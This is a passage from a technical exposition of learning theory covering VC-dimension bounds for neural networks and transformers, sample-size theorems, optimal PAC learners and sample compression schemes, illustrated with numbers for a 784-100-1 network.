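The same argument gives no factor of L for threshold units. Once the signs in a layer are fixed, its threshold units output constants, so the polynomials in the next layer contain only the next layer's weights, and each weight counts once. The output of an active ReLU still varies with the weights in earlier layers, so a weight counts in its own layer and again in every later layer. If ten layers have equally many weights, a weight counts 5.5 times on average. The average is close to L if most weights are near the input and close to 1 if most are near the output.

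If the 784-100-1 network has ReLU hidden units, its 78,500 first-layer weights count twice and its 101 output weights once. Setting the product equal to 2^m and solving for m gives a VC dimension of at most about 1.68 million, compared with at most 915,100 for threshold units.

### Reading bits from a weight

The extra factor of L is needed because a deep continuous network can read many bits from a single weight. Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir do this with a mixture of threshold units and linear units, which output their weighted sums. Suppose a weight stores the labels 1, 0, 1 as the binary fraction 0.101, which is 0.625. A threshold unit compares it with 1/2 and outputs the first bit, 1. A linear unit doubles the number and subtracts that bit, leaving 0.25. Comparing 0.25 with 1/2 gives the second bit, 0. Doubling again gives 0.5, and the last comparison gives the third bit, 1. The linear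 unit is needed to pass on the whole remainder, because a threshold unit outputs only one bit.

Each bit takes about two layers, so a network with L layers can read about L/2 bits from each of about W/2 weights. This gives a VC dimension of at least ⌊L/2⌋·⌊W/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, provided W is at least 10L − 14. The construction also works if every unit except the output unit is replaced with a smooth one.

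Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian read r bits at a time with ReLUs. Each block of r bits takes five layers, however large r is, but the number of units grows like 2^r. Setting r to half of log₂(W/L) balances the number of layers against the number of units and gives networks with a VC dimension of order WL log(W/L). When the depth is much smaller than the number of weights, as it is in practice, this matches the upper bound up to a constant factor. They also prove that no method of this kind can do better, because a ReLU network can recover even the last bit of an M-bit number only if M is at most of order L log(W/L).

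They also prove a bound in terms of U, the number of non-linear units. The number of polynomials needed to describe the network's label is at most exponential in U, so Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem gives a VC dimension of at most order WU. Networks that read one bit at a time reach this order, so the largest possible VC dimension is Θ(WU), meaning it lies between two constant multiples of WU. For the 784-100-1 network this bound is about 27 million, much looser than the other bound of 1.68 million. It is tighter for deep networks with only a few units in each layer.

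### Mixing linear and threshold units

A network of linear units computes only a linear function, so its VC dimension is at most W. The VC dimension of a network of threshold units is at most of order W log W. Koiran and Sontag proved in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* that networks with both kinds of unit can reach order W².

Koiran and Sontag's network receives two whole numbers x and y between 1 and n, and outputs the x-th bit of the y-th stored weight. With 19n − 13 weights, it can produce any labelling of the n² inputs. At n = 19 it shatters 361 points with 348 weights, and at n = 100 it shatters 10,000 points with 1,887. Maass's threshold network has to be far larger before its points outnumber its connections. The depth of Koiran and Sontag's network grows with n, so the result is consistent with the bound of order WL log W.

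The same rate holds for networks made only of sigmoids, smooth units whose output rises from 0 to 1. A sigmoid is nearly a threshold unit when its input weights are very large, and it acts like a linear unit when they are very small, because it then uses only a short, nearly straight part of its curve. The standard sigmoid contains an exponential, so Warren's theorem does not apply to it, and the upper bound is much weaker.

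| Type of unit | Order of the largest VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Linear | W |
| Threshold | W log W |
| ReLU | between WL log(W/L) and WL log W |
| Piecewise polynomial | at most WL² + WL log W |
| Standard sigmoid, any depth | between W² and W⁴ |

### Transformers

A transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, applies the same weights at every position of an input sequence. Its attention layers compute a score for each pair of positions, and these scores determine which positions pass information to which. The transformer's VC dimension can therefore depend on the input length S as well as on W and L.

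Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, analyse hard attention, in which each position receives information only from the positions with the highest score. The signs of the differences between scores determine which positions those are. Each attention unit adds on the order of S³ differences per example to the polynomials in the region count. The bound depends on the logarithm of the count, so the VC dimension is O(WL log(SW)).

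There are also transformers with a VC dimension of order WL(log S + log(W/L)). Their input sequence contains every possible word of a certain length. A sequence with 1,025 positions, for example, has room for all 1,024 ten-bit words. The weights store the address of one word, and looking it up sets ten labels at once. With about a million positions, one address sets twenty labels.

Practical transformers use softmax attention, which weights positions in proportion to exponentials of their scores. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces Warren's theorem with one by Askold Khovanskii for equations that combine polynomials and exponentials. The logarithm of Khovanskii's bound grows like the square of the number of exponentials. Softmax attention uses one exponential for each pair of positions, so for a fixed architecture the VC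 dimension is O(S⁴). The paper's best lower bound is only of order S.

Even this loose upper bound shows that a fixed architecture cannot compute every function. Consider the functions that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs in the input. The number of possible combinations of counts grows like S⁵, and the class of all such functions shatters a set with one string for each combination. For long inputs, the size of this set exceeds the O(S⁴) bound, so no fixed architecture can compute all of these functions, even if we choose new weights for each length.

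*Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters can shatter any number of real-valued sequences if the sequences are long enough. The number of parameters alone therefore cannot bound the transformer's VC dimension.

### Running a rule for many steps

Language models also reuse their weights over time. They generate one token (a word or part of a word), add it to the text and apply the same network again. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study a general form of this process in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. In their setup, a rule takes a string and outputs one symbol, which is added to the end of the string. This repeats for T steps, and the last symbol is the answer.

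The answers can be much harder to learn than the rule. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, give an example where each rule has an infinite sequence of bits. If the input is the beginning of that sequence, the rule writes the next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. This class has VC dimension 1, but its answers after T steps shatter the T strings 0, 00, 000, up to T zeros. If a rule's sequence begins with T zeros, its answer on j zeros is bit T + j of the sequence, and we can choose each of these bits freely.

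This growth is the fastest possible, up to a constant factor, because if the one-step class has VC dimension d, the class of final answers has VC dimension O(dT). Hanneke and colleagues show that essentially every growth rate between constant and linear in T occurs for some class.

### One threshold unit, run for T steps

Now let the rule be a single threshold unit that reads the last n bits and writes the next. With weights w₁, …, w_n, it writes 1 if

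w₁z_(t−1) + w₂z_(t−2) + … + w_n z_(t−n) ≥ 1,

where z_t is the bit at step t. With n = 2, w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, for instance, it writes 1 only when the last two bits are 1 and then 0. Starting from 10, it writes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so its answer is 1 if T is odd and 0 if T is even. The threshold is fixed at 1, so the unit has n adjustable numbers, and its VC dimension for a single step is n instead of n + 1.

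Counting threshold functions gives an upper bound on the VC dimension for every T. Two weight settings that compute the same function of n bits produce the same run from every starting string. The class of final answers therefore contains no more functions than the one-step class, whose log-count is about n². The VC dimension cannot exceed the log-count, so it is O(n²). For a unit with 784 inputs, the limit is about 608,000 points, compared with 784 for a single step.

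In *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions* (October 2026), Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel proved that for T ≥ n² the repeated unit has VC dimension at least n²/3024², and therefore Θ(n²). GPT Astra, a language model from OpenAI, found the main technique of the proof.

The proof arranges the labels in an m-by-m table, where m is a small fraction of n, and stores each row as a binary number in one of the weights. Each input specifies a row and a column, and the unit has to recover the corresponding digit.

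Threshold operations can recover a number's binary digits from the most significant to the least. Suppose a row contains the number 21, which is 10101 in binary. At each stage, the procedure adds the next digit's place value to the part of the number already recovered and tests whether the stored number is at least as large as the sum.

| Value of next digit | Recovered so far | Test | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
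| 16 | 0 | 21 ≥ 16, true | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 21 ≥ 24, false | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 21 ≥ 20, true | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 ≥ 22, false | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 21 ≥ 21, true | 1 |

The procedure has to store which row it is reading, the result of the latest test, the digits recovered so far and a pointer to the next digit. Updating each of these bits is a threshold operation. For example, a recovered digit's new value is 1 if twice its old value, plus its pointer bit, plus the test result, is at least 2.

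Making *one* unit perform all these operations is difficult. The proof stores the memory in a block of 378(m + 2) bits, most of which are always 0, and the unit writes the next block one bit at a time. Each weight applies to the bit a fixed distance back, whatever the unit is writing, so a weight meant for one operation could disturb another. To avoid this, the proof spaces out the bits so that their positions leave remainders of 3, 6, 15, 45 or 51 when divided by 63, depending on their role. The 20 differences between these remainders are all distinct modulo 63, so each distance belongs to only one kind of operation. The proof also stores most of the bits twice, side by side, so that pairs of opposite weights can cancel any remaining unwanted contributions.

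The inputs must also be fixed before the labels are chosen, which is possible because the first two blocks do not depend on the labels. Each input is a stretch of n bits from these blocks, with zeros in front, and its starting point determines which position the unit is writing at step T. The input for column s starts at a point that makes this the position of digit s. Recovered digits stay the same in all later blocks, so the construction works for every sufficiently large T.

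The constant makes the theorem purely asymptotic. The bound n²/3024² exceeds n only when n is above 9,144,576. The construction itself shatters m² points, where m is about n/378. This is more than the stated bound, and m² first exceeds n at about 145,000 inputs. For 784 inputs, the theorem guarantees only one shattered point.

For shorter runs, there is also a gap between the lower and upper bounds. If T is less than n², a smaller version of the construction shatters a number of points proportional to T. The general upper bound is of order nT, so a VC dimension of order n² is impossible unless T grows at least as fast as n.

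### Random bits

Language models usually sample each token from probabilities that the network computes. To model this, Doron-Arad and colleagues replace the threshold with a sigmoid, whose output is the probability that the next bit is 1. The predicted answer for an input is 1 if the last bit is more likely to be 1 than 0. For some T, the VC dimension of this class is at least exponential in n.

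The limit of n² no longer applies because a small change in a weight changes the probabilities even when the corresponding threshold function stays the same. A single real number can therefore hold exponentially many labels, as in the sine class. The proof encodes the labels as base-4 digits, and the input selects the digit in position j. The unit then generates a long series of random bits, whose odds of being 1 are proportional to 4^j times the stored number, and counts the 1s modulo 4. The probability that this count is 0 or 1 oscillates around 1/2 as the stored number changes, much like a cosine. Multiplying by 4^j moves the selected digit to the front, where it determines whether the probability is above or below 1/2.

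This construction has no practical counterpart. In its smallest case, a unit with 18,433 inputs runs for about 1.2 billion steps to shatter four points. The final probability provably differs from 1/2, but the difference may be smaller than 10^(−223), which is too small for any realistic number of trial runs to detect.

### Showing the intermediate steps

So far the learner has seen only the starting string and the final answer. For fixed accuracy and confidence, the number of such examples it needs to learn a repeated threshold unit grows like n². If each example also includes every bit written on the way to the answer, a number of examples proportional to n is enough, however many steps there are.

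Hanneke and colleagues derive this from a property of the learner that chooses the hyperplane separating the two labels with the widest possible margin. A run of T steps contains T ordinary examples for the one-step unit, each consisting of n bits and the bit that follows them. At most n + 1 of the examples determine the hyperplane, and removing any others leaves it unchanged.

The bound then does not depend on T, for the following reason. Take m + 1 random runs and set one aside at random. The n + 1 decisive examples come from at most n + 1 runs, so the probability that the run set aside contains one of them is at most (n+1)/(m+1). If it contains none, the learner finds the same hyperplane without it, and that hyperplane predicts every step of the run correctly. The expected error after m runs is therefore at most (n+1)/(m+1). For 784 inputs, 7,849 runs are enough to keep the expected error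 at or below 10 percent, however many steps each run has.

Hanneke and colleagues prove a similar result for every class of finite VC dimension, not just threshold units. When the steps are visible, the number of examples needed does not depend on T. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) sharpens their bound. It shows that, up to a constant, learning to reproduce the entire run takes no more examples than the usual bound for learning a single step, even though one wrong symbol makes the whole run an error.

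For transformers, T still has a small effect, because each new token lengthens the input for the next step. Yang and colleagues show that a learner that matches every visible step needs on the order of WL log((S+T)W) examples for fixed accuracy and confidence. No other learner can do substantially better in the worst case. They leave open how many examples a transformer needs if it sees only final answers.

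Visible steps can also make learning computationally easier. As Doron-Arad and colleagues note, Joshi and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn repeated threshold units from complete runs. Learning them from final answers alone is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions, even with enough examples.

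## From a VC dimension to a number of examples

To get from a VC dimension to a number of training examples, we use Vapnik and Chervonenkis's comparison of the training sample with an imaginary second sample. The proof is shortest when the learner fits every training example, so we give that case in full.

### Swapping examples between two samples

Call a function bad if its true error is above ε. If m is at least 8/ε, the probability that some bad function in the class fits all m training examples is at most

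2 · Π(2m) · 2^(−εm/2).

Suppose a bad function fits the whole training sample, and we draw a second sample of m examples from the same distribution. On average the function gets more than εm of these wrong, and by Chebyshev's inequality it gets at least εm/2 wrong with probability at least 1/2. So the probability that some bad function fits the training sample is at most twice the probability that some function makes no mistakes on the training sample and at least εm/2 on the second.

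We pair the i-th example of one sample with the i-th example of the other. For each pair, we toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two examples, along with their labels. All 2m examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the swaps don't change the probability of the event.

With the 2m examples fixed, only the coins are random. For one function that makes k mistakes on these examples, with k at least εm/2, the event requires all k mistakes to end up in the second sample. This can't happen if both members of some pair are mistakes. Otherwise the mistakes lie in k different pairs, and the coin for each of those pairs must put the mistake in the second sample, which happens for all k with probability 2^(−k). With ten mistakes, the probability is 1/1,024.

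As before, one function per labelling is enough, so there are at most Π(2m) cases. The union bound multiplies 2^(−εm/2) by Π(2m), and the factor of 2 comes from the first step.

Using the Sauer–Shelah lemma for Π(2m) and solving for the error gives the form in which Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, states the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that fits all m examples has a true error of at most

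2 · (d·log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)) / m.

### Where the assumptions enter

The proof uses the assumption of independent draws from a single distribution in two places. The second sample can be used to estimate future errors only if future examples come from the same distribution. The coin tosses also require the members of each pair to be interchangeable, which fails if, for example, the training examples are successive frames of one video.

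The class has to be fixed before the data arrive, because Π(2m) counts only the labellings of that class. A designer can still choose 20 architectures with similar growth functions in advance, try them all, and keep whichever fits. The union bound then has to cover 20 times as many labellings, which at ε = 0.1 requires only about 86 more examples. This doesn't work for an architecture invented after studying the data, because its labellings weren't included in the count.

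As with finite classes, the guarantee holds however the learner finds its function. The labels don't have to come from a function in the class. If no function in the class fits the data, the guarantee is still true, but there is no function for it to apply to.

The distribution drops out because Π(2m) is the largest count over all sets of 2m points. For one known distribution, the average number of labellings of 2m random points would do instead, and it may be far smaller. (There is also a technical condition, that the events have well-defined probabilities, which threshold networks satisfy.)

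### Baum and Haussler's sample size

Training rarely ends with a perfect fit, and Baum and Haussler allow for some mistakes. They start from a theorem of Vapnik's about relative deviations, which compares the gap between training error and true error with the size of the true error itself. For a threshold network, the probability that some choice of weights gets at most a fraction ε/2 of the training examples wrong, yet has a true error above ε, is at most

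8 · (2Nem/W)^W · e^(−εm/16).

As in the realizable bound for finite classes, the exponent contains ε and not ε². The power of W grows slowly with m and the exponential shrinks quickly, so the product becomes tiny once

m ≥ (32W/ε) · ln(32N/ε).

If the network then classifies a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the training examples correctly, its true error is at most ε, except with probability at most 8e^(−1.5W).

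For the 784-100-1 network and ε = 0.1, the first factor is 25.2 million and the logarithm is 10.4, so the formula gives about 261 million examples, or 3,323 per weight. If the network classifies 95 percent of these examples correctly, the theorem guarantees 90 percent accuracy on new ones.

Much of this number is unnecessary, because at 261 million examples the bound on the probability of failure is below 10^(−216,000), far lower than anyone needs. The table shows how many examples different versions of the argument require for the same network at δ = 0.05.

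| Condition on the function | How the bound is computed | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Fits all training examples | Swapping proof, labellings counted from W and N | 27.6 million |
| Fits all training examples | Swapping proof, using only d ≤ 911,800 | 184 million |
| Fits 95 percent | Baum and Haussler's bound, solved numerically | 176 million |
| Fits 95 percent | Baum and Haussler's formula | 261 million |
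| None | Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bound, 4Π(2m)e^(−ε²m/8) | 990 million |

In the first four rows, the conclusion is that the true error is at most 0.1. In the last row, the conclusion is that training error and true error differ by at most 0.1 for every function in the class.

The first two rows use the same theorem but differ by a factor of nearly seven. The second row replaces the count of labellings with the upper bound on the VC dimension, then uses the Sauer–Shelah lemma to turn that back into a count, which makes the result much looser. When a direct bound on the growth function is available, as it is here, it's better to get the sample size from that bound without using the VC dimension.

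Baum and Haussler call the constant 32 "undoubtably an overestimate" and expect the true constants to be closer to 1. Without the constant and the logarithm, the formula becomes W/ε, or ten examples per weight for 90 percent accuracy. Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler report that it works fairly well in practice. For this network, the rule gives 786,010 examples, about 1/330 of the number they proved sufficient.

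The count for networks with few non-zero weights also gives a sample size, with NE′ replacing N inside the logarithm, where E′ is the number of available connections. If training leaves only 1,000 of 78,500 connections non-zero, the number of examples required falls from 261 million to 7.6 million, even though the learner chose those connections after seeing the data.

### A distribution on which every learner fails

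An upper bound of this size might be an artefact of the proof. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, published in 1989, limit how much of it can be. They show that for ε ≤ 1/8, δ ≤ 1/100 and d ≥ 2, every learner needs at least

(d − 1) / (32ε)

examples on some distribution, with labels that some function in the class produces without error. The result holds for learners with unlimited computing power, and for learners whose output isn't in the class.

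The distribution puts all its probability on a shattered set of d points. One point is common and has probability 1 − 8ε. The other d − 1 points are rare and share the remaining 8ε equally. Because the class shatters the set, we can choose the labels of the rare points by tossing coins, and some function in the class will match them.

Suppose that the sample contains at most half of the rare points. The learner has no information about the labels of the others, so it is wrong on each with probability 1/2. On average it is therefore wrong on at least (d−1)/4 points, which have a total probability of at least 2ε. If the learner gets the common point right, its error is at most 8ε. Let p be the probability that the error exceeds ε. Then 2ε ≤ 8εp + ε(1−p), so p is at least 1/7. This probability is an average over the coin tosses that set the labels, so for at least one fixed labelling the error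 exceeds ε with probability at least 1/7.

The proof still needs a bound on how often so small a sample misses at least half of the rare points. Among (d−1)/(32ε) examples, the expected number of rare ones is (d−1)/4. By a standard tail bound, the probability of drawing at least twice that many is at most e^(−(d−1)/12), which is below 0.921 for every d ≥ 2. The learner therefore fails with probability at least 0.079/7, or about 0.011, just above the 0.01 that the theorem allows. The constants 32 and 1/100 are compatible, but the margin is narrow because the proof covers d = 2. For large d the tail bound is close to zero, and the lower bound on the failure probability rises to about 1/7.

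The 784-100-1 network with real inputs has a VC dimension of at least 81,536, so at ε = 0.1 it needs at least 25,480 examples on the worst distribution. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved the coefficient by a factor of 8/3, which would raise the minimum to about 67,900.

Bounding the average error is simpler and gives a still larger number of examples. Suppose each rare point has probability 1/m. A sample of m examples misses any given rare point with probability about 1/e, in which case the learner has to guess its label. The expected error is therefore about (d−1)/(2em), which is at least ε if there are fewer than (d−1)/(2eε) examples. For this network, that is about 150,000 examples.

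In the worst case, reaching 10 percent error therefore takes at least on the order of 150,000 examples and at most 27.6 million. The lower figure comes from a case where the label of one point carries no information about the label of any other, which is very unlike ordinary data.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues concluded in 1989 that finite VC dimension is the essential condition for learning that has to succeed whatever the distribution. The swapping proof gives a sample size that works for all distributions whenever the VC dimension is finite. No such sample size exists if the dimension is infinite, because the lower bound then exceeds every finite number.

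### Removing the logarithm

In the realizable case, the upper bound is of order (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, and the lower bounds together give (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Ehrenfeucht and his co-authors asked whether some learner always needs only the smaller number of examples, a question that stayed open until 2015.

Some empirical risk minimisers do need the extra factor of ln(1/ε). One example uses the class of functions on N equally likely points that output 1 on at most one point. This class has VC dimension 1. If the true function is 0 everywhere, a contrived but valid minimiser returns the function that outputs 1 on the first point missing from the sample. It fits the data perfectly, but its error stays at 1/N until the sample contains every point. Collecting all N points takes about N·ln N draws, because the last few points take many draws to appear. For ε just below 1/N, this is about (1/ε)·ln(1/ε)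 draws.

This minimiser is a poor choice, since the function that is 0 everywhere fits just as well. But Høgsgaard notes that for some classes the logarithm is unavoidable for every *proper* learner, meaning one that returns a function from the class. A learner that avoids the logarithm for every class must therefore sometimes return a function outside the class.

Hanneke (2015) uses a majority vote in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, building on work by Hans Simon. Suppose one classifier has error rate r, and a second fits m further examples that are independent of the first. About rm of those examples fall where the first classifier is wrong. The usual bound, applied to that region alone, gives the second classifier an error rate there of order d·log(rm/d)/(rm). Multiplying by r gives the probability that both are wrong, which is of order d·log(rm/d)/m. If r is a constant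 times d/m, the logarithm is also a constant, so this probability is of order d/m.

Hanneke applies this step recursively. Each vote combines three smaller votes, whose classifiers train on heavily overlapping parts of the data. The resulting method needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples for every class and every distribution. With m examples it uses about m^0.79 voters, or 57,000 for a million examples, each trained on two thirds of the data. In 2023 Kasper Green Larsen proved that bagging, an old heuristic that takes a vote over classifiers trained on random resamples, is also optimal. For a million examples and δ = 0.05, bagging needs about 316 voters.

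Three classifiers are enough for an optimal majority vote. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains one minimiser on each and takes the majority. It proves that the *expected* error is of order d/m, which a single minimiser can't guarantee, and conjectures that the vote is also optimal with high probability. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, June 2026) proves the conjecture, with a proof that Rawal and Zhivotovskiy used a language model to shorten. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, so the main task is to bound the overlap between two independent error regions.

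In the example with N points, the awkward minimiser now has to leave out the same first point in two separate blocks, which soon becomes unlikely. For a million points and 95 percent confidence, a single minimiser needs about 16.8 million draws and the vote about 10.3 million. For a thousand points, the single minimiser needs fewer draws than the vote, 9,880 compared with 10,250, because each voter is trained on only a third of the data.

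The proved constants are much less favourable than this. With n examples in all, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem bounds the error by 10^7·(d + log(1/δ))/n. The old bound for a single minimiser has a factor of 2·log₂(2en/d) in place of the 10^7, so the old, "suboptimal" bound is smaller until n/d reaches roughly 2^(5,000,000). The new theorem settles how the number of examples needed grows as ε shrinks, but its constant is too large for choosing a sample size.

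### When no function is free of errors

In the agnostic case, the number of examples needed is of order d/ε² instead of d/ε, unless the true error L* of the best function in the class is small. The label at each point of a shattered set may be random, like the toss of a slightly biased coin, and when the bias is of order ε, it takes about 1/ε² tosses to find out which side is more likely. Devroye and Lugosi proved that no learner can avoid the 1/ε² dependence when L* is fixed and positive.

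Between the two cases, the best possible excess over L* from n examples is of order

√(L*·(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

When L* = 0, only the second term remains, and when L* is a fixed positive constant, the first dominates. Empirical risk minimisers attain the d/ε² rate in the latter, agnostic case, but their known guarantee has extra logarithmic factors as L* approaches zero. In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy gave the first learner that matches the formula at every fixed L*, in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*.

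Their learner starts with a different task, which is to predict one missing label from n inputs and the other n − 1 labels. Every labelling of the inputs is a corner of a cube in n dimensions. Hiding one label leaves two possible completions, which are the ends of an edge. If we draw an arrow on every edge in advance, the prediction is the end that the arrow points to. If we then hide each label in turn, the learner makes one mistake for each arrow that leaves the true labelling.

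For example, cut-offs cannot label two points 01. Suppose the arrows run from 00 to 10, from 10 to 11, and from 01 to both of its neighbours. Following the arrows gives one mistake if the true labels are 00 or 10, and none if they are 11. If the true labels are 01, it gives two mistakes, while the best cut-off makes one.

Mathiasen and his co-authors prove that arrows always exist for which the number of mistakes is at most

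ρ + 120·√(dρ) + 7,202d,

where ρ is the number of mistakes made by the best function in the class. The coefficient of ρ has to be exactly 1, because anything larger would leave the learner a fixed multiple of L* behind the best function. An earlier construction by Philip Long had 15. To get a classifier for new inputs, the learner averages the predictions based on many initial stretches of the training data, and uses the last third of the data to choose the threshold that turns the average into a 0 or a 1.

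The theorem bounds the excess by 2·10^8 times the formula above, with log(48/δ) in place of log(1/δ). The abstract keeps log(1/δ) and raises the constant to 7·10^8. If the 784-100-1 network has its smallest possible VC dimension, 81,536, and L* = 0.05, then by the theorem about 1.6 × 10^22 examples are enough to come within 0.1 of the best function with 95 percent confidence. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bound, applied with ε/2 to an ordinary empirical risk minimiser, gives 4.3 billion.

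A rate that is "optimal up to constants" therefore gives a practitioner little help in deciding how many examples to collect. The proved constant is an upper limit, and the best one for this learner may be millions of times smaller. The matching lower bound has an unspecified constant, and it concerns the hardest class with a given VC dimension, not threshold networks in particular. For the 784-100-1 network, d is known only to within a factor of 11. The rate also doesn't account for computation. A cube for n examples has 2^n corners, and the learner needs arrows on all its edges.

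For threshold networks with real inputs, the agnostic penalty remains even when the labels have no noise and the network is merely too small to represent the rule behind them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, where each input has one correct label but no function in the class gets them all right. The number of examples needed depends on the class's diameter, the largest number of inputs on which two of its functions disagree. If the diameter is a finite number K, the requirement grows like 1/ε, with a factor of about K^(1/3) for fixed d and δ, and the learner achieves this partly by memorising labels it has seen. If the diameter is infinite, as it is for these networks, the requirement is still at least of order 1/ε², because when inputs almost never repeat, a learner cannot tell a complicated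 enough rule from noise.

### Guarantees from sample compression

All the guarantees so far depend on how many labellings the class can produce or how its classifiers overlap. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proposed a different kind of guarantee in 1986. If a few training examples are enough to reconstruct a function that fits all the rest, the rest serve as a test of that function.

For rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, the label is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside. A compressor keeps at most four of the examples labelled 1: a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest. A reconstructor given only those examples returns the smallest such rectangle that contains them. This rectangle contains every example labelled 1, and it lies inside the true rectangle, so it excludes every example labelled 0.

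Any particular choice of four examples determines a rectangle without using the other m − 4. If that rectangle's error exceeds ε, it agrees with all the other examples with probability at most (1−ε)^(m−4). There are C(m,4) ways to choose four examples, plus a few ways to choose fewer, so the union bound for finite classes applies to the resulting list of rectangles, even though the list depends on the data. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 205 examples, compared with 931 from the swapping proof with d = 4.

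A general compression scheme may also send some extra bits. If it keeps k examples and sends b bits, on the order of (k + b)/ε training examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. The widest-margin learner in the previous section is such a scheme with k = n + 1. It is also *stable*, meaning that removing examples it didn't keep doesn't change its output. For stable schemes, the bound doesn't need the log(1/ε) factor.

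So a class that allows compression is learnable. Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether, conversely, every class of finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that O(d) examples are enough. Some classes need at least d, and nobody has found a class of functions with two labels that needs more. For general classes, the first bound that didn't grow with the sample came in 2016, when Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff constructed a scheme of size 2^(O(d)). As recently as October, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) listed closing this exponential gap as an open problem.

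In November, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reduced the size to O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) bits in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*. The proof was found by Cogentic, an AI system that runs many agents on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Cogentic was given the conjecture with no hints about how to prove it. It first found a scheme of size about d^16, then lowered the exponent to 6, 3 and finally 2, for about $344 in total. The human authors simplified the proof and connected it to earlier work.

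The scheme uses most of its examples without their labels. The compressor and reconstructor use the same ordering of the functions in the class, fixed beforehand. The compressor sends w unlabelled points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class can label these points in at most (w+1)^d ways. For each labelling, the reconstructor takes the first function in the ordering that produces it, which gives a fairly short list of candidates. The compressor also sends O(d log d) labelled examples, which determine a weighted vote among the candidates. After each of these examples, the reconstructor lowers the weights of the candidates that got it wrong. The final vote uses each candidate's average weight over all rounds.

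The vote labels the whole sample correctly if some weighting of the candidates puts at most a quarter of its weight on the wrong label at every sample point. The compressor searches in rounds for a list of candidates with such a weighting. It groups together functions that label the points chosen so far identically, and maintains a probability distribution over the functions. Each round either finishes the search or adds O(d log d) points that raise the entropy of the groups' probabilities by more than 1/128 of a bit. There are at most (w+1)^d groups, so the entropy can't exceed d·log₂(w+1), and O(d log d) rounds are enough. The number of points in a final batch is of the same order as the total from all the rounds.

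Here too the constants are large. For d = 1, the proof's limit on the number of unlabelled points is more than 2.1 billion, although a cut-off rule can be compressed to one example, the largest with label 1. A scheme of size about d² also leads to a sample size of about d²/ε, worse than the d/ε that the majority votes already achieve. The theorem does add a partial converse, since it shows that whatever can be learned from data can also be summarised by a number of examples that is polynomial in d, however large the sample.

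This scheme reconstructs a function by taking a vote, so the result may lie outside the class. Chernikov (2026) later showed in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that a scheme can always return a member of the class, but the proved bound on its size is again 2^(O(d)). Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture that size O(d) is enough remains open for both kinds of scheme.

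## What the bounds say about a trained network

For the 784-100-1 network, the theorems require tens or hundreds of millions of examples. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of the right size, 28 by 28 pixels. Gaps like this have led many people to say that the theory predicts failure for large networks, and that their success refutes it. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), for example, states that classical theory "predicts overfitting with large models" and breaks down when they generalise well. The argument has three steps:

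1. The network's VC dimension exceeds its number of training examples.
2. So the theorem guarantees nothing about its true error.
3. So the network will do badly on new examples.

### Testing the steps on MNIST

Suppose the 784-100-1 network has to tell odd digits from even ones. Step 1 is true because the network's VC dimension is at least 81,536. Step 2 is also true. For 90 percent accuracy, Baum and Haussler's formula requires 261 million examples, about 4,350 times as many as MNIST has. Even the lowest bound in the previous section requires 460 times as many as MNIST has.

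Counting the labellings more carefully would not bring the bound on the error rate below 100 percent. If a network fits all m examples, the swapping proof limits its true error to 2·(log₂Π(2m) + log₂(2/δ))/m. For MNIST, m is 60,000. The network can shatter 81,536 points, which is fewer than 2m, so Π(2m) is at least 2^81,536 and the bound is at least 272 percent.

Step 3 does not follow. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that finite capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but a learner can succeed without a guarantee. The lower bounds don't support step 3 either, because they prove only that each learner fails on some distribution. For example, if the inputs are 81,536 equally likely shattered points with coin-toss labels, a sample of 60,000 misses about 48 percent of them, so every learner has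 an expected error of at least 24 percent. Handwritten digits differ from this example because images that look alike usually show the same digit.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) shows that the step is invalid, using an artificial learner as a counterexample. The inputs are strings of, say, 40 random bits, and the correct label is 1 if at most half of the bits are 1. The learner returns this rule, except that it mislabels the complement of every training input (the string with all its bits reversed) unless the complement is also in the training set. After 60,000 examples, the returned rule is wrong on at most 60,000 of the 2^40 strings, so its true error is at most about 1 in 18 million.

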